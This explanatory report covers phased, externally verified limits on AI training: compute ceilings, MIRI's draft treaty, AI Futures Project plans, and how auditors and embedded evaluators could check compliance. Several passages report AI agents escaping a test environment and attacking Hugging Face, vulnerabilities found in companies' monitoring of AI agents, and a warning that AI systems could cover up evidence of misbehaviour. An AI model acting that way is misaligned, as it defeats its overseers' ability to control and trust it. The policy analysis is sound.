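# Phased, externally verified limits on AI training: how long they should last and how they should be reviewed

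## What is a phased limit on AI training, and who proposes one?

A phased limit on AI training is a ceiling on how large or how fast AI training may grow, which changes in stages under rules fixed in advance. Developers may not train above the ceiling, or may not use AI for certain kinds of AI research, until a set date or until they meet some requirement. Then the next stage begins, usually with a higher ceiling. The limit is externally verified if an outside observer, such as an auditor, an inspector or a foreign government, checks compliance instead of relying on the developer's own report. A pause is a limit with a ceiling of zero for the activity it covers.

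At the end of November 2026, the only limits in force were a few measures that AI companies had placed on themselves and could drop. One was a 14-day waiting period at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Longer and stricter limits have only been proposed, in essays, open letters, bills and research papers.

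### Training, inference and compute

The AI models at issue here are very large collections of numbers, called weights. In training, software runs data through a model, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As a rule of thumb, training a language model of the usual design takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the training data.

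The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A single AI chip doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need nearly 1,600 years to do that, so developers split the work among many chips. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026, probably took more than 100,000 chips running for four to six months. Most schemes for outside checks rely on the fact that an operation of that size is hard to hide.

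A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, and it can be either pretraining or post-training. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge dataset by predicting what comes next. Post-training refines the model afterward with methods that include reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the best guide to how AI is advancing. He says in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that the later techniques bring out what a pretrained model can do. A limit on pretraining alone would leave post-training free to grow, so whoever drafts a limit has to specify whether it covers pretraining, post-training or both.

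Inference means running a model that has already been trained, for example to answer a question or write a program. Under a ceiling on training, people could keep using every existing model. But AI agents that write code and run experiments for the next model are also doing inference, which a ceiling on training compute does not limit. The prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, has therefore led to separate proposals that restrict what a new model may work on.

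Last, algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as methods and data improve, which loosens any fixed limit on compute. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP allows a model that previously required 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

### The four parts of a limit

Anyone who drafts such a limit has to decide what it covers, what its phases are, who checks compliance, and when it ends or comes up for review. These four choices can't be made separately, and an invented example shows why.

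Suppose a law caps every training run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4, for one year. Inspectors visit each developer once a quarter. The law lapses at the end of the year unless the legislature renews it. If it is renewed and no inspection has found a violation, the cap rises to 10^27 FLOP.

A developer with 100,000 chips of the speed given above performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day and would need about 145 days to reach the ceiling, so any run that breaks the law must span at least one quarterly visit. With 400,000 chips, the same developer would need only 36 days and could start and finish an illegal run between two visits. Quarterly visits would then no longer be an adequate check, and the drafters would need more frequent visits, continuous monitoring, or a second ceiling, on the number of chips.

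If algorithmic efficiency doubles during the year, a training run at the ceiling in month twelve produces a model as capable as 10^27 FLOP would have produced in month one. Developers would then have reached the second phase's level of capability without a vote by legislators.

The law's expiry also causes problems. If inspectors need six weeks to write up each quarter, the fourth report comes out after the law has lapsed, so the legislature has only three reports when it votes on renewal. Because the law lapses by default, opponents can end the limit just by delaying that vote. Developers could then immediately start training with whatever chips they bought during the year, an accumulation known as an overhang. A two-year term would give the legislature more reports, but efficiency gains would erode the ceiling for twice as long.

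### Why some people want limits and others oppose them

The main argument for a limit is that it would provide more time to reduce the risks. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend it on alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Security work also takes time. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this helped the company move staff to security and find and fix over 18,000 issues,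 by its own count, in its internal systems (The Straits Times). Regulators and auditors, most of whom have yet to build up any capacity in this field, would need longer than six weeks.

The limit is shared because a company that slows down alone expects to lose ground to the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem.

Opponents of these limits first point to the benefits the world would forgo, especially in medicine and science. Amodei (2026) supports slowing AI development but shares this objection to stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because of the lost benefits, because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, and because he believes developers can build AI safely.

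The objection that rivals would not stop is the one most open to evidence, and the evidence is mixed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they were less able to learn from US models and borrow proven methods. If so, an American slowdown would slow China as well. These are one analyst's estimates of something nobody has tried, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that the United States would still lose a chunk of its lead under restrictions on compute or automated research.

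Others object to the power a limit would give the state. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, argues that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have that power. He adds that regulating the largest companies lets them write the rules and shut out newcomers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his criticism. It is an argument, not a finding, and applies much more to laws than to voluntary measures, but a drafter can't answer it without specifying who may extend a limit and on what grounds.

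### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of autumn 2026

The idea reached a wide audience in March 2023 through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. The signers called on all AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. They said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside experts. OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth rate of compute, and the signers replied that this point had come.

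The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation suggests. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute said the pause would not cover AI research in general or systems already on the market, and that very few developers could train a system large enough to be covered.

The letter also lacked detail on the four parts of a limit. It gave no way to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", set no phases and named no verifier. It called for a pause of at least six months but did not state what would end it. The signers wanted protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but under the letter's terms the pause could end without them. No general pause followed. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute (2023) pointed to hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law.

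On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It opened with 1,134 signatures, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Within days, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison put the count at 1,324, including Pachocki and Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to back joint work among countries on technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

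The statement asks for a way to slow down, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. It also sets no ceiling or date. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and linked that to the regulatory mood: officials had recently forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of a model, and Anthropic had suspended two of its own for several weeks to comply with export controls. Those interventions concerned access to finished models and put no ceiling on training.

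The discussion turned from tools to actual limits after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment over the summer and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Amodei cited that attack in a first essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which set out three steps: embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's), coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed, but the American and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, records that President Trump refused ("whoever wins AI wins") and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times complained the plan was meant to hold China back.

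That same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In October, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, published a plan to halt production of chips that can train new models, creating a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a milestone. He did not specify the milestone or who would verify it, as IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes.

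On 30 November, Amodei's second essay and an OpenAI statement by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, appeared within hours of each other. The two companies differ mainly over who decides, with OpenAI's leaders wanting an agreement among developers and Amodei wanting a law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei's proposed law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help to build its successors. Anthropic already has its own 14-day waiting period, but Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

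Some critics think these proposals don't go far enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute has been collecting signatures since 2025 for a ban on superintelligence that would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of the same danger, has drafted a treaty with no end date.

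| Length | Measure or proposal | Status, end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before a new frontier model helps to build the next | In force, voluntary |
| At least 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run | In force, voluntary |
| 60 to 90 days, extendable | Amodei's waiting period for US law | On paper |
| At least 6 months | Future of Life Institute letter of 2023: no training beyond GPT-4 | On paper, never adopted |
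| About 10 years | Hardwired pause on chips that can train new models | On paper |
| No fixed end | Pachocki's common limits, until monitoring reaches a milestone | On paper |
| No fixed end | Ban on superintelligence until scientific consensus and public support | On paper |
| No fixed end | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | On paper |
| Permanent | Casar and Sanders bill against superintelligent AI | Bill, not law |

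## What would be limited, and in what stages?

Nobody can control AI progress directly, so a limit has to apply to a proxy for it. The main candidates are the FLOP used in a single training run, the share of a company's compute that goes to research, the age or ability of the models allowed to do AI research, the supply of new chips, and the risk that outside experts assign to a company's work. Only the limit on model age has a counterpart in force, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period. The other limits described here are proposals.

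### What can be capped

Most drafters start by limiting FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer has to plan and pay for them before a large run begins. A FLOP count is objective, and regulators can step in before the model exists. Limits could instead be based on tests of what models can do, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) objects that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody has thought of. The European Union's AI Act already contains a FLOP threshold, although crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban.

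But the count does not capture gains in algorithmic efficiency, or the improvements a finished model gets from post-training or from working longer on each question.

A single cap on the share of compute used for research covers experiments, pretraining and post-training. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. They suggest capping the first share at 15%, which would shift compute toward serving customers and safety research.

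But capping the share of compute that a company spends on capability research does not cap the amount. A company that cuts that share from 64% to 15% will be using as much compute for capability research as before once its total compute has grown a little more than fourfold. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. A company whose compute grew at that pace would undo the cut in about 15 months, unless the regulator lowered the cap first.

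The third option restricts the tools that researchers may use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The faster AI improves, the more this rule would restrict researchers. If the length of the software tasks that AI can handle doubled every seven months, a nine-month-old model could manage tasks about 40% as long as the newest model could. If it doubled every two months, the figure would be about 4%. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is coming may therefore find the rule acceptable, since they would expect it to restrict researchers less. The rule would also give the public access to new models before their developers could use them for research.

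However, it does not restrict human researchers or large training runs. An auditor would also have to decide whether a given coding session counts as AI research, and if safety work were exempt, companies would have a reason to label other research as safety work.

Limiting chip production is the least selective option. Barnett and colleagues describe a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips. Its main advantage is that rival states could check it from outside, using satellite images of chip plants and readings of their electricity use. Chips already installed would keep running, so how much a moratorium achieves depends on how early it starts. It would also deprive hospitals and laboratories of chips they would have used only for inference. The hardwired pause proposed in October 2026 would reduce this problem by permitting new chips that can run models but not train them.

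The AI Futures Project regards assessed risk as the ideal thing to cap, since all the other quantities are proxies for it. A FLOP ceiling, for example, treats careful and reckless companies alike. But assessors would have to rely on judgment, because the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened can't be measured directly. Companies would press them for a low number, and a government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. Either kind of pressure would be hard to prove. Compute limits are easier to check because auditors can count chips.

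### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the full text of a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead it, and it rests mainly on FLOP. The drafters would rather cap what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. (Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 does use a measured quantity, perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts text.)

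| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft (on paper) |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of older models | Banned |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The upper threshold is a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. By the drafters' count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by the middle of 2025. The limit would therefore halt all frontier training while permitting smaller models. People could keep using existing models, since the draft allows inference in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and because better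 methods would make later models trained with the same FLOP more capable.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A technical body set up under the treaty could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

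The cluster rule is meant to make the FLOP rule enforceable. An H100 is an Nvidia chip that was standard in AI data centers when the proposal was written, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore do small runs easily, but a banned run would take years. The protection is weaker for post-training. On the same figures, 16 chips would reach the 10^23 ceiling in about 73 days, so a determined group could illegally retrain a powerful older model without owning a cluster that had to be declared. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to fall to eight chips, but they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

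Countries would have 120 days to locate their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. The draft also discusses doing this in steps, with ten days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 for those above 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller sites. That would suit inspectors who are still learning the job, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller sites.

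An appendix describes how the world might get from today's situation to this treaty in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese heads of state rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both countries begin tracking chips and start research on verification.
2. Officials set up secure channels. Once a year, each government tells the other in confidence what its most consequential AI systems do, what hardware they use, and where its data centers are. Model weights and algorithms stay secret. The two governments also give notice of training runs above an agreed size, and other countries begin to make voluntary disclosures.
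3. The two governments negotiate the ban on large runs, the consolidation of chips and the restrictions on research. They test ways of checking what a chip is being used for.
4. The agreement takes effect, with its thresholds and inspections.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and the concentration of power.
6. The world puts the solutions into practice and develops superintelligence safely, with the oversight still in place.

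None of these stages has a date. Political agreement between Washington and Beijing moves the process through the first three stages, and the step to the fourth also depends on whether the checks work. Leaving the fifth stage depends on a condition, for which the proposal's suggestions include an alignment field with a years-long record of success and an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence.

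No ceiling applies until stage four. This late start is in tension with the drafters' warning that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes monitoring harder. They call the sequence a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and defend staging on the grounds that arms control has usually come about in stages.

In the *Appendixes* to his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes that the US government start by asking companies to stop any training run above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's figure. Within about a year, developers would have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP, and any fast-linked cluster equal to roughly a thousand H100s would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. An international agency and legally binding caps would follow. The United States could lift its pause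 if other countries refused to take similar steps. Setting the ceiling first would put a limit in place sooner, but hardly anyone could check compliance during the first phase.

### Does a FLOP cap miss too much?

The main objection to a FLOP cap is that capability increasingly comes from other sources. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several trend curves to four measures of capability and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, driven by reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Their gains come largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining and from extra inference on each question, so a cap on pretraining alone would have left much of this advance unrestricted.

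Better training methods are also a problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They worry more about a sudden jump. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Regulators could prepare for a steady decline, but they might get no warning of another jump of that size.

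One response is to count more kinds of computation toward the limit. The MIRI draft includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, which is why post-training has its own ceiling. Aguirre goes further and counts every computation that fed into the model, including the preparation of its data. Suppose a developer uses distillation, training a small model with 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a large one that took 10^27. Under his rule, the large model's computation counts toward the small one's total, which puts it just above his cap. This closes the most obvious loophole, but he exempts trial models that a human has looked at and discarded. A company could therefore run thousands of experiments in search of a better method without using any of its allowance.

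Aguirre also caps inference, at 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do. Barnett and colleagues likewise treat training, post-training and inference as separate activities that an authority might need to restrict. They rate the monitoring of chip use through special hardware features or software as low in technical readiness, which they define as having no working prototypes. But they consider controls on whole data centers, such as limits on the links between chips, ready now.

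A regulator could also lower the cap as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use capability tests to do this, even though they reject them as the trigger. Whenever a model trained with less compute matched an earlier one on a broad set of tests, an expert panel would reduce the permitted FLOP. That would handle gradual progress, provided the panel could see the models. The panel would learn of a breakthrough inside a company only after someone had trained a model with it.

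The MIRI draft would ban research that leads to breakthroughs, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier methods, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The list of approved techniques would also help, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would be evidence of forbidden research. Even so, ideas are much easier to hide than data centers, and monitoring scientists is more intrusive than anything else in the draft.

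The objection therefore defeats a FLOP cap used alone for many years. It is weaker against a short-lived cap, or one that counts post-training compute and falls as methods improve. None of these replies deals with the risk that an existing model is already good enough to do AI research through inference. Scher and colleagues concede that their framework focuses on training, and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

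### The AI Futures Project's sequence for the United States

The AI Futures Project avoids FLOP ceilings in its plan for American regulation. Its August 2026 post, which the team presents as tentative, sets out four options. The government would start with the simplest and move to the harder ones as it became able to run them, choosing between the second and third.

The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. This requirement would take almost no preparation, but companies could use the pause to stockpile data for later training, and their engineers could keep making inference cheaper. The team sees the pause as a stopgap and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

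Under the second option, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers, which would keep revenue coming in, and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies would also agree not to train on customer data or buy data generated by other AI systems, so that customers' use would not help train the next model.

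The publication rule exists because regulators can't reliably tell safety research from capability research, and much work is both. A company that must publish its code and results has little reason to spend this compute on capabilities, because it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything won't test safety methods on its best secret models. The team would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, adjust the exceptions until the research was useful, and then raise the share to 25%.

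The team's modeling suggests that the third option, the nine-month rule on models, would allow faster progress than the minimum shares at first and slower progress later, when AI systems are more capable. By the team's reasoning, this is an advantage over a fixed share, which gains most of its time early, because extra time is most useful when the danger is greatest and when AI can help with alignment research. The team considers the inputs to its modeling highly uncertain, so the projections are better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

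The fourth and last is the risk ceiling. Several outside organizations with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could then make room for further advances by choosing safer but less efficient methods, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved.

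The 1% figure comes from an illustration in which a full-speed transition carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and the ceiling reduces that chance to about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% risk per month would together reach 40% in about 17 months. The team acknowledges that this ceiling is enormously high compared with the limit in aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve.

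Each later stage of this plan begins when the checks it needs are ready. Minimum shares replace the pause once auditors can confirm how companies use their compute, or the nine-month rule replaces it once they can recognize AI research. The risk ceiling can begin only once there are competent assessors. During the second phase, the government would also raise or lower the required shares according to how fast models' measured capabilities were improving. No step has a date, so if nobody builds the auditing capacity, the country either stays in a pause that was supposed to be brief or abandons it.

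By November, the organization's emphasis had changed. Larsen and Dean's plan starts with regular reports on how companies use their compute, verified by an independent auditor, and only then introduces the 15% cap. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the reports come first because almost any restriction on research, including a rule about the age of models, fails if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

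The cap is looser than the 5% left over in August. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress through recursive self-improvement) by a year. They expect that year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

### When should a limit start?

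MIRI's researchers want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. They argue that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one, and that once one exists, controlling training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to police how people use the model, perhaps wherever a copy exists. When the researchers wrote the draft, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so a limit on training looked sufficient.

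That premise is weaker now. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's models had beaten two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved an improvement of 97%, compared with the researchers' 23%, in a similar amount of time. This is one experiment by a company on its own models. But if models can already do useful research, MIRI's reasoning implies that a limit must also cover some inference, and that MIRI's preferred moment is passing or has passed.

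The AI Futures Project gave a later starting point in its August post. It was confident that aggressive limits should begin at roughly the full automation of coding, when a company would rather fire all its human programmers than give up AI. Team members' median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members clearly favored starting aggressive limits right away, while others expected little or no benefit from that, but all wanted to pilot moderate limits immediately.

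They also saw the danger in waiting. The government might change its mind, or experts might not agree that coding was fully automated until AI had passed a more dangerous milestone. In November Lifland wrote that companies should begin to slow down "as soon as possible".

IFP proposes setting thresholds now and acting only if developers cross them. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with companies and outside experts to decide which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and how much automation is too much. If developers crossed a threshold, officials would consider moving compute and staff from that research to safety work, society's defenses, or wider use of existing AI. IFP says current evidence does not justify such a shift. Because a slowdown would forgo benefits, IFP wants measures that do little harm if the risks turn out to be small.

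There is reasonable evidence for waiting. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks show its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Epoch AI's finding about reasoning models concerns an earlier acceleration. Fully automated research might also only sustain the current rate of progress.

The plan's weakness is its trigger. IFP itself expects that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, and companies hold most of the information that would reveal it, with no duty to disclose it. A threshold only helps if someone outside can see when a company crosses it and has the power to respond before the next model arrives, so IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for the center and better disclosure by companies. MIRI and the AI Futures Project want similar groundwork, so the three groups disagree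 much less about building the checks than about when to make a limit binding.

In practice, the start may depend on a different condition, the American lead over China. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Without a specific figure, a limit could be postponed indefinitely. If the implicit answer is "as large as possible", she argues, the United States will always have a reason to get further ahead first.

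Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US lead is already sufficient, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and this matters more than a few months' advantage in research. He recognizes that the argument would weaken if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not.

A binding American limit also needs votes in Congress. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The 60 Senate votes needed to get past a filibuster look attainable for an AI bill. But President Trump opposes slowing frontier AI development, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favor, supporters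 would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

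## What can outside observers check?

An observer who works inside an AI company can tell when training runs took place and roughly what the company used its chips for, if its records are complete. Rival states can find each other's large data centers and confirm that chips are off, but they have no tested way to learn what a running chip is computing without also learning its owner's secrets.

Few of these checks are in force. Anthropic has voluntarily hosted embedded evaluators, and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to do the same. Regular audits of how companies use their compute are still only proposals, and so are all schemes for one state to inspect another's data centers.

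### What a company's records can show

A large data center uses scheduling software to assign chips to jobs. The software records who asked for the chips, how many they got, and when the job began and ended. An auditor can add up the chip time and compare the total with what the company's chips could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. In 30 days they can perform about 10^26 FLOP. If the recorded jobs account for 97% of that, the auditor has about 3 × 10^24 FLOP left to explain.

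Whether the gap matters depends on the limit. With a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP per run, the gap is too small to worry about. With the ceiling of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty, it is enough for three banned runs a month. Under the 15% cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean propose, a company that reported exactly 15% could be at 18%. A drafter who tightens the limit from one phase to the next therefore has to make the audit more exact as well.

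Records can also be wrong. An auditor can test them by picking entries at random, re-running a short piece of each job on other chips, and comparing the results. This requires the company's code and training data, which it guards closely. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 such tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The tests provide no evidence about jobs missing from the log. To find those, the auditor needs information that the people who keep the log don't control, such as electricity bills, chip purchases and contracts with cloud providers.

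The purpose of the compute is harder to establish. The log may show that one team used 5,000 chips for three days, but somebody still has to read the code and decide whether the job was safety research. The compute reports that Lifland proposes would depend on thousands of such judgments. Anthropic's 14-day wait instead calls for a record of which model each employee or AI agent used and for what task.

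Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Many employees work on a frontier training run. They know when it started and may mention a project that the accounts leave out, especially without a manager in the room. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic, has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Whistleblowers can speak up between an auditor's visits, and a channel for them exposes few of the company's secrets. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because staff may not know about a violation, may fear for their jobs, or may own shares in the company.

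Using several kinds of evidence helps only if they don't all fail together. Nobody has measured how often each kind would expose a banned training run, but suppose that records, interviews and electricity data each had a 60% chance of doing so. If their failures were unrelated, the three together would expose the run about 94% of the time. If the same few managers supplied all three, the figure could be close to 60%.

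Outsiders have tested AI companies' internal monitoring by attacking it. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 probing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI in the autumn and also found a number of vulnerabilities. These systems look for misbehaving agents rather than banned training runs, but an auditor of the 14-day wait would need similar logs. METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their misbehavior, and it wants companies to treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security.

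### METR's work at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), based in Berkeley, California, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. In the autumn of 2026 it had two separate arrangements with Anthropic. In the first, which ran from 12 August to 29 October, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The second is the embedded-evaluator program that Anthropic announced on 15 October. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the assessment "began well before and is separate from" the embedded program.

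The embedded program is in force. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

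Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

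The ban on seeing model architecture could make a FLOP limit harder to check. If the ban covers the number of weights, an evaluator can't use the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token and has to estimate the total from chip time and an assumption about how efficiently the chips ran. This estimate would be accurate enough to check a run at half the ceiling, but perhaps not one at 95% of it.

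#### The assessment and its figures

The earlier assessment is the best available example of what an outsider can establish with good access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists what Anthropic provided: figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's own forecasts.

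METR could use this material to date training runs that the public had never heard of. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anyone enforcing a training limit needs this kind of information, and similar records should show whether Anthropic really delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks.

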